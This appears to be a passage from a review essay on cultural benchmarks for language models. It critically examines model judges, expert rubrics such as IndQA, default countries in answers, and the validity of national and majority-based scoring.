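Model judges agree much more closely with people when they have a definite answer to check against. In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), a collection of traditional riddles from many communities, individual judges reached a kappa of 0.79 to 0.81 with human markers, about the same as the humans reached with each other. In *The Culture Within*, two judges checked whether a response matched a written social norm, with kappas of 0.72 and 0.73. They passed about 49% of responses where people passed 59%, so model judges aren't always more lenient than people.

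Even with a reference answer, judges handle unexpected answers badly. In *CulturalRiddles*, they rejected 25% to 29% of answers that people accepted as valid but that differed from the expected one, compared with only about 5% of the answers that people had simply marked correct. The automatic scoring in XCR-Bench has the same weakness.

The reliability of a model judge can depend on the language, too. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of earlier studies, cites very low agreement between a model judge and people when the judge compared pairs of answers in Marathi, Bengali and Punjabi. A judge can also be consistent without being right. *Toward Cultural Alignment* (2026) had a judge mark errors in AI-written stories for five African communities. On the Hausa stories, its marks were largely the same from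 run to run, with an overlap score of 0.82 out of 1, but their overlap with the errors people had marked was 0.20, even counting partial matches. People also agreed with each other less than the judge agreed with itself, so the human marks are an uncertain standard.

### Finding cultural errors in long answers

A request for a story or advice has no reference answer, so a judge has to notice errors by itself. *JuICE* (2026) measures how well judges do this. It contains 1,050 answers about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh, with 7,470 marked errors. Two native speakers and two models searched each answer for errors. The researchers kept an error only if every native speaker who checked it agreed.

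Many of the errors neither match nor contradict any particular fact. A story set in Bangladesh puts its hero in a coffee shop, but local readers would expect a roadside tea stall. A story set in Indonesia presents the scent of jasmine as a pleasant city smell, but Indonesian readers associate it with funerals and ceremonies. One answer recommends black garlic in Korean chocolate truffles. A fact-checking method adapted from earlier research passed this answer because, according to a reference source, garlic bread in Korea is often sweet.

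The researchers tested ten models as judges. Precision is the share of a judge's marked passages that match a real error, recall is the share of real errors that the judge finds, and the F1 score combines the two. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a precision of 0.46, a recall of 0.55 and an F1 score of 0.51. GPT-5.5 scored 0.50 and Claude Opus 4.7 0.44. Claude marked far fewer passages, but a larger share of them matched real errors.

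Recall varied with the kind of error. The table gives the range for the six best judges.

| Kind of error | Type | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Plain language mistake | Thin | 0.36–0.72 |
| Wrong fact about a culture | Thin | 0.38–0.69 |
| Custom described too broadly or too narrowly | Thick | 0.28–0.47 |
| Wrong associations, as with jasmine | Thick | 0.25–0.55 |
| Essential context left out | Thick | 0.19–0.31 |

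Omissions are the hardest to find, probably because nothing in the text points to them. But the labels are approximate, because a model assigned most of them and agreed with people only moderately in a sample (a kappa of 0.56, compared with 0.59 between two people).

The overall scores also need some care. People marked an average of 2.3 errors per answer, but the final set has about seven, so many of the errors came from the two models that helped to build it. People had missed these errors but accepted them when shown them. Including them favours newer versions of the same models. On the errors that people had found, no judge had a recall above 0.48. Measured precision may be too low, because a judge gets no credit for a real error that nobody else noticed or that one native speaker disputed.

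Giving a judge both definitions and examples of each kind of error helped a little. The recall of Gemma 4, an open Google model, rose by about seven percentage points on thick errors and four or five on thin ones. But it also wrongly flagged more passages, so its F1 score rose only from 0.43 to 0.44. When the examples covered only thin errors, it found fewer of most kinds of thick error than it did with no examples.

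### Marking schemes written by experts

A rubric gives the judge some of the knowledge it may lack by listing what a good answer to a particular question should include or avoid, with points for each item. OpenAI's *Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes a benchmark of this kind, with 2,278 questions about Indian culture in 12 languages, including Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English. The topics include food, religion, literature and everyday life.

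OpenAI recruited 261 experts, including journalists, a dictionary editor and a Punjabi composer. They wrote difficult questions in their own languages, each with a rubric, an ideal answer and an English translation. Other experts reviewed the results. A model checks whether an answer meets each item in the rubric, and the score is the points earned divided by the points available. OpenAI didn't report in its announcement how often this model agreed with the experts.

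The exam-preparation site Adda247 lists the scores from November 2025.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 34.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29.7% |
| Grok 4 | 28.5% |
| OpenAI o3 (high reasoning) | 28.1% |
| GPT-4o | 20.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 12.1% |

These scores are low partly by design. Before finalising the set, OpenAI tried each question on its own strongest models (GPT-4o, o3, GPT-4.5 and, for some questions, GPT-5) and kept only those that most of them failed to answer acceptably. This process would probably have dropped questions that OpenAI's models could answer but Gemini couldn't, while keeping those that only Gemini could answer. OpenAI acknowledges that this could put its models at a disadvantage, so GPT-5's lead of 0.6 points over Gemini 2.5 Pro is weak evidence of which model knew more about India.

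OpenAI intends to use the benchmark to track its own models over time, but the filter affects that comparison too. It disadvantaged GPT-4o and o3 on every question but GPT-5 on only some, which probably exaggerates GPT-5's improvement over them. GPT-4 Turbo, which wasn't used in the filtering, provides a partial check. It still scored lowest, so the upward trend isn't just a result of the filtering. All these models have since been replaced, and their successors would be easier to compare fairly because none of them was used in the filtering.

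*Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues, July 2026), a study by the company Perle AI, examines how closely a model judge follows an expert's rubric. Native speakers wrote 103 questions in Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic and marked three models' answers. One question asks what Iraqis call the 25,000 and 10,000 dinar notes, whose nicknames come from their colours, red and green. An answer can earn up to 37 points: 10 for each name, 8 for explaining the colours, 5 for keeping to the two notes and 4 for natural Iraqi Arabic.

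The expert then adds penalties for the errors in each answer. Meta's Muse Spark earned none of the 37 points and lost 26, for a score of −70%. Its errors included giving slang terms for other sums of money and tracing the names to inflation after 2003. The penalties make long answers risky. On other questions, Muse Spark often gave the right term, then lost points for inventing unrequested background.

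Five judges applied the same rubrics. Their scores differed from the experts' by an average of 10 to 13 percentage points. GPT-5.4 came closest, and the other four were too lenient on average. All five were less accurate on cultural questions than on linguistic ones. GPT-5.4's average difference was 12 points on cultural questions and 8 on linguistic ones.

These differences probably make the judges look better than they are. The experts wrote penalties only for errors they had already found, and the judges received the list. A judge that confirmed every listed error would have matched the expert on that half of the rubric. In *JuICE*, judges had to find the errors themselves, and they missed about half. The design also explains some of the leniency, because wrongly rejecting a listed error can only raise the score.

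Abdoli and colleagues found that Egyptian experts marked more leniently than Iraqi ones, so differences in scores may not be due to knowledge alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 67% on Egyptian cultural questions and 17% on Iraqi ones. Per answer, the Iraqi experts recorded terms or customs from the wrong place about 117 times as often as the Egyptian experts, but recorded invented facts only 1.7 times as often. Experts can agree more easily on whether a fact is invented, so much of the larger difference probably comes from how they marked. Only one expert marked each answer, and the researchers suggest having both groups mark some of the same answers to separate strict marking from weak knowledge.

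## What the gaps follow: rarity, language and default examples

A model may handle the kola-nut rite poorly for one of three reasons. It may have learned nothing about the rite. It may have learned about it from English text but be unable to use that knowledge when the question is in Igbo. Or it may explain the rite well when asked about it but never mention it when asked how people welcome guests. The first failure calls for more text about Igbo customs, the second for better training in Igbo, and the third for a change in the model's default examples. A single score can't show which failure occurred, because each benchmark question usually appears in only one language and names the place it concerns.

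### Rarity

Training adjusts a model to predict text, so the model should be more accurate about a custom that appears on thousands of pages than about one that appears on two. To test this, researchers need to know how often each concept occurred in the training data, which most large developers don't publish. Researchers therefore estimate frequency from other measures, such as the number of search results, the number of searches or the length of a Wikipedia article. For example, CUNIT relied on Google results for its finding that GPT-3.5 did better on well-known objects.

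Search counts are a poor measure of exposure. They reflect the web on the day of the search, whereas developers filter their training data and remove duplicates. They also include pages that name something without explaining it. A hundred shop listings for a cheongsam add a hundred to its count but contain little about who wears it and when. A search for "honggaitou" in the Latin alphabet also misses most of the Chinese pages about it.

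*CPopQA* (Jiang and Joshi, 2023) tests whether models have learned how well known different concepts are. It covers 459 holidays from 58 countries. Each question lists two, three or five holidays from one country, and the model has to rank them by popularity in the United States or Britain. The reference ranking is based on how often each holiday's name appears, on average, in American or British books published from 1800 to 2019.

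Counting names can mislead when different holidays share a name. One sample question ranks Indian holidays by their popularity in the United States, with Independence Day first and Gandhi Jayanti, Gandhi's birthday, last. But most mentions of "Independence Day" in American books surely refer to the Fourth of July. In another question, New Year's Day ranks first among Fijian holidays for reasons unrelated to Fiji.

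The table shows how often each method picked the most popular holiday in the American version.

| Method | Two holidays | Three holidays | Five holidays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 33% | 20% |
| Number of Google searches | 57% | 37% | 27% |
| Length of Wikipedia description | 59% | 54% | 47% |
| GPT-3.5 | 55% | 59% | 62% |

Google searches predicted the book ranking only slightly better than guessing, so two common proxies for popularity barely match. Six Americans ranked ten holidays from each of five countries, and their rankings correlated moderately with the book counts, at about 0.6. Those holidays had the highest counts, so they should have been the easiest to rank.

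GPT-3.5 did oddly well on lists of five holidays, though it got the full order right only 7% of the time. A list of five is more likely than a pair to include a holiday that everybody knows, such as New Year's Day, and a model can pick that one out while knowing little about the others. On pairs, all four models were more accurate with holidays unique to populous countries than with those unique to small ones, which fits the idea that rare concepts are harder. A more direct test would count how often each holiday is mentioned in the public training data of a model such as OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI.

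### Language

A model that does worse in Bengali than in English may lack knowledge of Bengali customs or may just read Bengali badly. Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *The Masked Advantage*, which covers English and 13 other languages. They gave 79 models general multiple-choice questions, which need no local knowledge, and local ones, which native speakers confirmed depend on local history, law, festivals, food or similar matters. The local questions came mostly from regional exams and benchmarks. Each model answered both kinds in English and in the local language.

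If a model reads the local language badly, it should score lower in that language on both local questions and other questions. If it also recalls local facts more easily in that language, its score on the local questions should fall less, or even rise. To separate these effects, Zhang and colleagues subtract the change in score on the other questions from the change on the local ones.

They don't subtract percentages, because a gain of a few points means more near the top of the scale than in the middle. Instead they use item response theory, a method from exam design that gives each model an ability and each question a difficulty:

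P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the model's ability and b is the question's difficulty. When the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of being right. The researchers assume that translation doesn't change a question's difficulty, so any difference between languages counts as a difference in ability. In this invented example, every question has a difficulty of 0.

| | English | Local language | Difference in ability |
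|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 80% correct, ability 1.39 | 60% correct, ability 0.41 | −0.98 |
| Local questions | 55% correct, ability 0.20 | 50% correct, ability 0.00 | −0.20 |

On the local questions alone, the model seems to know the culture slightly better in English. But switching from English to the local language hurts it far less on those questions than on the general ones. Zhang and colleagues call the difference, −0.20 − (−0.98) = 0.78, the knowledge gap, and a positive value favours the local language.

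Their actual results look much like this. The next table groups the 13 languages by how much digital text and data they have, from least to most.

| Languages | General questions | Local questions | Knowledge gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telugu, Nepali | −1.22 | −0.27 | 0.95 |
| Bengali, Greek | −0.95 | −0.26 | 0.70 |
| Hindi, Persian, Korean, Polish, Dutch | −0.76 | −0.07 | 0.68 |
| Arabic, Japanese, Chinese, French | −0.54 | +0.22 | 0.77 |

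On general questions, no model did better in any local language than in English. The average difference was −0.79, enough to take a model from 70% correct to about 51%. On local questions, models did clearly better in the local language when it was Chinese or French, but in most other cases they did as well or better in English. The knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. The four commercial models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, lost the least on general questions. Even without the correction, they did better on local questions in most local languages than in English.

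Part of the knowledge gap may come from translation. The general questions were translated from an English test, while the local ones were originally in the local language and Claude Sonnet 4 translated them into English. A translated question can be slightly harder because it loses a nuance, or because the model saw the original during training. Either effect would lower the local-language score on general questions and the English score on local ones, and both changes would widen the knowledge gap. Native speakers rejected poor translations, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Translation may also explain part of the gap between languages in Macaron, whose writers worked from English. A set of general questions written first in Chinese or Bengali would help show how much translation matters.

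The results also leave out the hardest cases. Zhang and colleagues dropped models that scored 35% or less on any set of questions, and none of their languages comes from sub-Saharan Africa. Some sets are small, with 73 local questions in Japanese and 75 in Polish. The results still support the modest conclusion that a low score in a local language is weak evidence that a model lacks the facts.

### Knowledge that needs a prompt

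Most pumpkins in Japan are green. When researchers asked GPT-4o in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, it answered orange, but when they asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered green. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) measured how common this pattern is in English, Turkish, Russian, French and Bengali. Most of their questions offer an American option and a local one, such as two first names. They compared answers to local-language questions that named no country with answers to English questions that began with a phrase such as "I live in Turkey".

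Naming the country usually raised the share of local answers by more than 10 percentage points. The gain was 37 points for the smaller Llama 3.1 model and 20 for the larger one. The largest gain was 68 points, for Aya, a small multilingual model, on the Bengali questions. The comparison also changes the language, so these figures combine the effects of language and country. Some of the Bengali gap probably comes from the reading difficulty that Zhang and colleagues tried to subtract.

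The researchers also tried steering, which changes a model's internal activity instead of its prompt. They recorded the activity of Gemma 2 9B, a small model from 2024, on prompts that did and didn't mention the country, and averaged the difference. Adding this average difference while the model answered made it more likely to choose the local option. The table gives the share of local answers, where guessing would give 50%.

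| Questions | No country named | Steering | Country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 43% | 80% | 100% |
| First names | 61% | 74% | 91% |
| Cultural questions written by OpenAI's o1 | 56% | 61% | 79% |
| Questions from CulturalBench | 75% | 77% | 86% |

The large gains on cities and names are weak evidence about missing knowledge. If a question in French asks for a likely city and gives no country, an American city isn't really a mistake. GPT-4o refused to answer 64% of the city questions without a country, which seems reasonable. The CulturalBench questions are closer to tests of fact. Naming the country raised scores on them by 11 points, and steering recovered two or three of those points. So Gemma had some facts that it failed to use, but fewer than the gains on the city questions suggest.

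One local word, such as the name of a dish or a currency, closed much of the gap. Questions in the benchmarks from earlier sections can contain such words. The word "honggaitou" already points the model to China, so a high score on questions that include it doesn't show what the model would say about weddings to a Chinese user who never mentions the word.

Veselovsky and colleagues had models write each of 24 short stories 30 times. When the prompt named a country, the stories were slightly more alike, and a model judge found them more stereotyped. Steered stories from Gemma were more varied than those with the country in the prompt, and the judge rated them less stereotyped and more faithful to the culture. Nobody from the cultures concerned rated the stories, so the claim about faithfulness needs checking.

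### Which countries come up unasked

An underspecified prompt names no country, so the answer shows which cultures a model brings up by default. Stepanyan and colleagues used their SCALE collection to count the countries that appear in such answers. In August and September 2025, they gave Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o prompts such as "My friend is a chef, what dishes can I recommend to them?", with five prompts for each of SCALE's seven categories. The figures below are the percentages of answers that included something from each country.

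| Country | Food, Gemini | Food, GPT-4o | Festivals, Gemini | Festivals, GPT-4o | All seven, Gemini | All seven, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 | 60 | 80 | 92 | 63 | 53 |
| China | 20 | 52 | 84 | 96 | 34 | 42 |
| India | 16 | 44 | 80 | 96 | 33 | 39 |
| Spain | 28 | 44 | 0 | 8 | 31 | 31 |
| Canada | 20 | 16 | 76 | 88 | 27 | 22 |
| Japan | 36 | 36 | 24 | 68 | 15 | 22 |
| Ethiopia | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 4 | 12 |
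| Nigeria | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 5 |

The United States came up most often overall and on food, but much of its overall lead came from sport and landmarks. Gemini mentioned American athletes in 96% of its answers about sportspeople. On festivals, China and India came up about as often as the United States.

The festival figures look unreliable, however. Canada appears in most answers and Spain in almost none, even though one prompt asks for the world's most unique festivals and Spain has a famous tomato-throwing festival. Holidays that many countries share, such as Christmas, may have counted for some countries and not others, depending on SCALE's lists. GPT-4o's figures for clothing and historical events are also identical for all 29 countries, so at least one set must be wrong, as must many of its overall averages. Every published share is a multiple of 4%, which suggests 25 answers per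 category, or five per prompt. A single prompt can therefore give a country a 20% share.

*MAKIEVAL* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) counts the cultural items mentioned in longer texts. A typical prompt is "Write a short text (around 50 words) about a person having dinner." Other versions add a country or a name typical of one, such as Juan. GPT-4o mini picks out the dishes, garments, drinks, books, music or means of transport in each text. A program then looks up each item in Wikidata, where Peking duck has the same identification number in Chinese and English, so the researchers can compare texts without translating them. If a word has several entries, the program follows each entry's links to broader categories. For "lemon" in a text about dinner, it keeps the entry whose links lead to food and discards the one for the film of the same name.

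The program calculates four measures from the matched items:

- granularity, the share of specific items, such as a named dish instead of "vegetables"
- diversity, the number of different items
- specificity, the share of items that come from the country in the prompt
- consensus, the overlap between the items in two languages, with the same formula as CUNIT's similarity

In one example, three German texts about an American reader mention *To Kill a Mockingbird*, *The Old Man and the Sea* and *The Hobbit*. Diversity is 3, and specificity is 2/3 because *The Hobbit* is British.

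When the prompt named no country, a small Llama 3.1 model tended to mention items from places where people speak the prompt's language, such as Turkish items in Turkish. English was an exception, since about 4% of the items in the English texts were Italian and only 0.4% were American. The method probably undercounts American defaults, because Wikidata may not assign items as widespread as steak and T-shirts to a country.

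Naming a country in English usually produced more local items than naming it in the local language. For India, the same Llama model's specificity rose by 17 percentage points in English and 9 in Hindi. This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result, but Zhao and colleagues did not correct for how well a model writes Hindi. They also tried Hausa and Yoruba but dropped them because the open models' texts were often unrelated to the prompts.

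### Japan ahead of the United States

In *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026) tested which countries models choose when a question doesn't specify a place. The researchers, from the University of the Basque Country and Cardiff University, wrote 1,320 questions with GPT-5.1's help and translated them into 23 other languages. The questions cover 66 subjects, from daily meals to traditional dances, and each tells the model to be brief and choose a place itself. GPT-4o mini identified the countries in each answer, with 98% accuracy on a sample of 264.

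The eight models usually chose a country where the language of the question is official. The table shows the share of such answers for each model and how many times each mentioned Japan and the United States in other languages.

| Model | Countries of the question's language | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 78% | 811 | 944 |
| Magistral Small | 73% | 1,754 | 1,254 |
| Qwen3 Next | 71% | 1,861 | 483 |
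| DeepSeek V3.2 | 69% | 2,104 | 1,006 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 2,701 | 1,074 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 65% | 1,601 | 1,200 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 1,493 | 1,493 |
| Command R | 43% | 936 | 2,064 |

Japan led for five models and the United States for two, with one tie. The totals are 13,261 for Japan and 9,518 for the United States, but the comparison favours Japan because it leaves out American examples in answers to English questions, and English is where Japan got its highest count (2,893). Without the English and Japanese questions, the totals are 10,368 and 8,782, and each country leads in 11 of the remaining 22 languages. "All LLMs" in the title is therefore an exaggeration. Even so, the models mentioned Japan in their English answers nearly as often as they mentioned all the countries with English as an official language combined.

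Models also named more countries in languages with more text in Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages (rank correlation 0.84). They named an average of 157 countries in English and 38 in Amharic. A language's share of Common Crawl is another proxy for what models saw in training, and probably a better one than search results for a single garment.

To find out where the preference comes from, Fernandez de Landa and colleagues compared eight base models, which have only learned to continue text, with versions that had gone through instruction tuning, the further training that turns them into assistants. They measured how evenly the answers were spread using entropy, which is 0 if every answer names the same country and 1 if all the countries come up equally often. Instruction tuning lowered entropy in seven of the eight models. In Llama 3.1 8B, it fell from 0.78 to 0.66, even though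 the number of countries named rose from 109 to 174. Six of the eight models named more countries after tuning, but tuning usually concentrated the answers on a few of them, mainly the United States and Japan.

In all four OLMo models the researchers tested, most or all of the drop came in the first stage of tuning, when the model learns from example answers. If many of those examples mention Japan, that could explain the preference, but the researchers didn't examine them. The comparison was only in English, and a base model doesn't treat a question as a request, so some of its variety may just be less relevant text. *Location Not Found* (2026) reduces this problem by first showing both kinds of model the same three solved questions, such as 2 + 2, whose answers are universal.

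### Beyond a simple Western bias

Earlier studies gave good reasons to speak of a Western bias. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) found that five OpenAI models expressed values close to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. *Not All Countries Celebrate Thanksgiving* reported that GPT models often answered questions asked in other languages with holidays or songs from English-speaking culture.

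Newer results are mixed on whether models default to American culture. In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026), 60% of Gemma 2 9B's answers to prompts that named no country were closest to American or British culture, out of 22 countries. But in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), models rated how acceptable everyday behaviour is without being told which society to consider, and the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th of 90 societies in how closely it matched their ratings, depending on the model.

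Differences between the tasks explain some of the disagreement. A model that writes about dinner without naming a place has to assume an ordinary setting, which can be American. A model told to choose a place may choose Japan because it seems distinctive, as a travel writer might. A model can therefore mention Japan often and still make American assumptions in answers that name no country.

The divide seems to be between a few famous countries and the rest, rather than between Western and non-Western countries. Japan, China and India come up often, while Nigerian and Indonesian food each appeared in at most 4% of the answers in SCALE's test. Even when a country is mentioned often, the answers can vary very little. Zhao and colleagues asked for a text about an American with a favourite book, and in one case 499 of 500 answers chose *To Kill a Mockingbird*.

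## Whether the benchmarks measure cultural understanding

Benchmark builders give their scores names such as "cultural knowledge" or "cultural competence". A score has construct validity if it measures what it is named for. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026) examines the construct validity of an etiquette test called NormAd, and cites evidence that small changes to a prompt can affect cultural scores more than any real difference between cultures does.

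The broadest criticism comes from anthropology. *Hire Your Anthropologist!* (AlKhamissi and colleagues, final version March 2026) sorts 20 hand-picked text benchmarks by how they frame culture. The four framings are knowledge (facts and symbols), preference (shared values), dynamics (what people do and mean in a particular situation) and bias (stereotypes). Most of the prominent benchmarks use the first two. The paper also marks each benchmark for six problems, though its table has 21 rows instead of 20.

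| Problem | Benchmarks marked, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Material comes from platforms with mostly Western, urban users | 20 |
| A few annotators stand for a whole group | 16 |
| Survey-style answers oversimplify moral judgements | 7 |
| Countries stand in for cultures | 6 |
| Majority answers count as the truth | 6 |
| Questions lack their social or historical context | 4 |

These counts are rough. CulturalBench isn't marked in the table as treating countries as cultures, though it sorts its questions by country or region. Two benchmarks criticised in the text for lacking context aren't marked for it in the table either. Many of the 21 benchmarks test stereotypes or moral judgements, so the criticism needs checking against questions about dishes, garments and rituals.

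### Countries in place of cultures

A test of Singaporean food could easily include only Chinese dishes. Wu, Chin and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Incorporating Diverse Perspectives in Cultural Alignment* to show that a national label can hide differences within a country. Malay and Indian Singaporeans have their own dishes, and some people eat only halal or vegetarian food. A country can also be too small a unit, since customs such as halal rules apply far beyond Singapore.

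Wu and colleagues at Amazon surveyed 105 text datasets and recorded how each one defines its cultural groups and what it asks about. This table shows some of their results, and a dataset can be counted in more than one row.

| Group defined by | Datasets | Subject | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Region | 80 | Social and political relations | 59 |
| Language | 61 | Speech and language | 49 |
| Gender | 13 | Food and drink | 19 |
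| Socioeconomic status | 12 | Physical world | 17 |
| Religion | 8 | Clothing and grooming | 6 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | Kinship | 5 |

In Wu and colleagues' survey, 76% of the datasets define a group by region. The 37.9% they report is region's share of all the group labels they assigned. Only seven datasets define a group by ethnicity, which is how a dataset would have to define the people who practise the Igbo kola-nut rite. Six cover clothing, and the survey's chart of subjects has no entry for ritual. The survey excluded datasets with pictures, where food and clothing are more common.

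The best defence of national scores is that they are reasonable evidence for some uses, provided that the builders say which use they have in mind. In *Culture is Not Trivia*, Zhou, Bamman and Bleaman (2025) criticise national labels but argue that much of this work aims at localisation, a more modest goal than cultural competence. Localisation means adapting a product to a stated audience, as software companies have long done. A website that offers Spanish rarely lets users choose a regional variety, and it is still useful. The country is the right unit for one of their examples, an image generator that should show the local currency, but not for another, a shopping program that must not buy food against a user's religious rules.

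### Variation within a culture

Even a well-chosen group contains people who do things differently. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five regions of India 611 questions about everyday life, and accepted a regional answer if at least four of the five agreed. All five regions had an accepted answer to 132 questions, and those answers matched on only 52 of them (39%). Asked about games at harvest festivals, people in the south named jallikattu, a bull-taming contest, and people in central India named kite flying.

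The share of questions with the same answer everywhere was 6.0% for food and 1.8% (two of 109) for festivals and rituals. These figures are much lower than 39% partly because they include questions on which some region had no agreed answer. With only five people per region, agreement is easy to miss. If 90% of people in every region followed a custom, all five regions would pass the four-out-of-five rule only about 65% of the time.

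The matching was also strict. "Silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations, as did "jewelry" and "bangles" in an example about regional gifts for new parents. Compared two at a time, regions gave matching answers to 60% to 68% of the questions that both had answered. Customs clearly vary a great deal across India, but a national list of them would still have some value.

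The strict matching also affects the models' results. On questions that named a region, eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave fully correct answers only 13% to 21% of the time and partly correct answers another 61% to 75% of the time. The models seem to know the general custom but not the local version, which is more useful to know than the low share of fully correct answers.

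Wu and colleagues classed 102 of their 105 datasets as majority-focused and only three as diversity-aware. Those three cover opinions and values, not food or clothing. The classification depends largely on scoring, since a dataset that compares answers with a single key counts as majority-focused. DOSA is in that group even though its builders collected artifacts state by state from the people who use them. The figure of 102 is therefore better evidence of how rarely scoring allows for variation than of how carefully builders collect their items.

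A question about a culture can have a correct answer even when people's answers vary. *Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (2024) explains how Cultural Consensus Theory sets out when agreement among people can count as knowledge. Researchers can use the theory to test whether a group has a shared answer before they mark anyone against that answer. *Carefully Considering Culture* also compares agreement among models with agreement among people. If the models agree more than the people do, their answers make the culture look more uniform than it is.

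### Customs frozen in time

A question might ask whether alcohol is available in Saudi Arabia, with "no" as the reference answer. Wu and colleagues point out that Riyadh's diplomatic quarter now has licensed venues for non-Muslim diplomats. A model that mentioned these venues would give a more accurate answer than the reference, but could still be marked wrong.

A test with one right answer per question can miss cultural change. The best measurements of this problem concern attitudes. *ChronoCulture* (Saha, Khurana and colleagues, 2026) compared 10,360 pairs of survey results from 72 countries, each pair covering the same question in the same country in two different years. In 68% of the pairs where opinion had shifted, the most common answer stayed the same. The share of Bangladeshis who thought army rule "very bad", for example, fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but this was still the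 most common answer, so a test with one right answer would have missed the change.

Models also miss much of this change. When the researchers asked six models to predict the answers for both years, both predictions were closer to the same year's results in at least 80% of each model's pairs. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (Daryani, Bogen and Daepp, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. These models placed 40 countries near their latest survey positions, though several years behind, and understated how far those countries had moved.

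Nobody seems to have made the same comparison for objects, where the problem may be smaller. The traditional use of the honggaitou is a historical fact, though the number of brides who wear one can change within a generation. A benchmark builder can deal with much of this by dating each item and making clear whether it is about what brides traditionally wore or what they wear now.

### Famous things and ordinary life

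A list can be accurate and still consist mostly of what strikes visitors. Zhou and colleagues explain how this happens when a program such as CANDLE collects statements from the web. People in the American Midwest call fizzy drinks "pop", but someone who grew up saying it has little reason to write about it, so those who do are mostly people who noticed a difference. Zhou and colleagues conclude that such collections contain only stereotypes, by which they mean anything about a group that people comment on, whether or not it is true. The main problem is coverage, since these collections leave out customs that nobody remarks on.

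In *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026) tried to fix this with rules for question writers. They object to clichés, such as how Greeks celebrate New Year's Day, and to encyclopedic facts about great artists and novelists, which any model can learn from the web. Their 15 guidelines include these:

- Anyone who grew up and went to school in Portugal should know the answer.
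- The question should sound natural in conversation and not mention Portugal.
- People from other Portuguese-speaking countries should give a different answer.
- Ideally, ChatGPT and similar models should get it wrong.

Tuguesice-PT is a test of 327 questions that nine students wrote and a separate team checked. For comparison, the researchers made a Portuguese version of BLEnD, whose questions are shared across countries and don't always fit the country being tested. They tested Llama models and Gervásio models, which are Llama models trained further for Portuguese. Each model answered once with the question alone and once with an instruction to assume Portuguese culture.

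| Model | Tuguesice-PT, question alone | Tuguesice-PT, culture named | BLEnD-PT, question alone | BLEnD-PT, culture named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B | 39.8% | 60.9% | 51.7% | 53.5% |
| Llama 70B | 25.7% | 63.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| Gervásio 8B | 11.3% | 38.5% | 41.8% | 42.7% |
| Llama 8B | 9.8% | 40.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 35.8% | 77.7% | 55.2% | 54.7% |

When models were given only the question, the new test separated the two large ones by 14 points, compared with less than 2 on BLEnD-PT. It barely separated the two small ones, whose 1.5-point gap amounts to five questions. Branco and colleagues conclude that their guidelines are better at distinguishing specialised models from general ones. That holds for the large pair, but naming the culture reversed the order at both sizes. The specialised models had apparently learned to assume that questions were about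 Portugal, rather than learning more facts about the country.

Branco and colleagues believe that naming the culture in a question gives models a hint that inflates their scores. But one of their example questions asks in what year "the republican revolution" took place, and the answer depends on the country. Without the culture named, the test therefore measures both knowledge of Portugal and a tendency to default to Portugal. Both matter to a Portuguese user, and running every question with and without the culture named, as the researchers did, is a good way to separate them.

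The guidelines don't bring the test much closer to ordinary life either. The examples that pass are about the first king, the finance minister during the pandemic and the number of World Cups the national team has won. One is about food, but the answer is "the capital of stone soup", not who eats the soup or when. Writers return to history and football because each question must have a short factual answer that every schoolchild knows.

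Famous items are still worth testing, because most members of the culture know them and a model should too. Many local people would also fail a test made entirely of obscure customs.

### Whose sources count

The kind of evidence that benchmark builders accept for answers limits the questions they can ask. SimpleQA, a general-knowledge benchmark that OpenAI released in 2024, has 4,326 short questions, each with "a single, indisputable answer" backed by web sources. Many cultural benchmarks follow the same rule. *Whose Facts Count?* (Zahra, Sk. and Chung, 2026) audited all of SimpleQA's questions.

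SimpleQA has 128 questions about Colombia, and 117 of them, all from one contributor, ask when a municipality was founded. A count of questions by country would therefore make Colombia look very well covered. Without the Colombian questions, only 234 questions, about 5% of the test, concern the Global South. The founding dates also reflect one kind of record. The answer for the town of Sonsón, for example, is a date from the Spanish colonial administration, which leaves out whatever happened there before.

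Encyclopedias such as Wikipedia and Britannica were the main source for 73% of the questions, and community sources for under 0.1%. The audit's claim that every question requires English-language archives is too strong, because its own scoring put every question in the category "primarily English; alternatives exist". Its breakdown of 15,401 links also classes every source outside Wikipedia as English, which is hard to believe.

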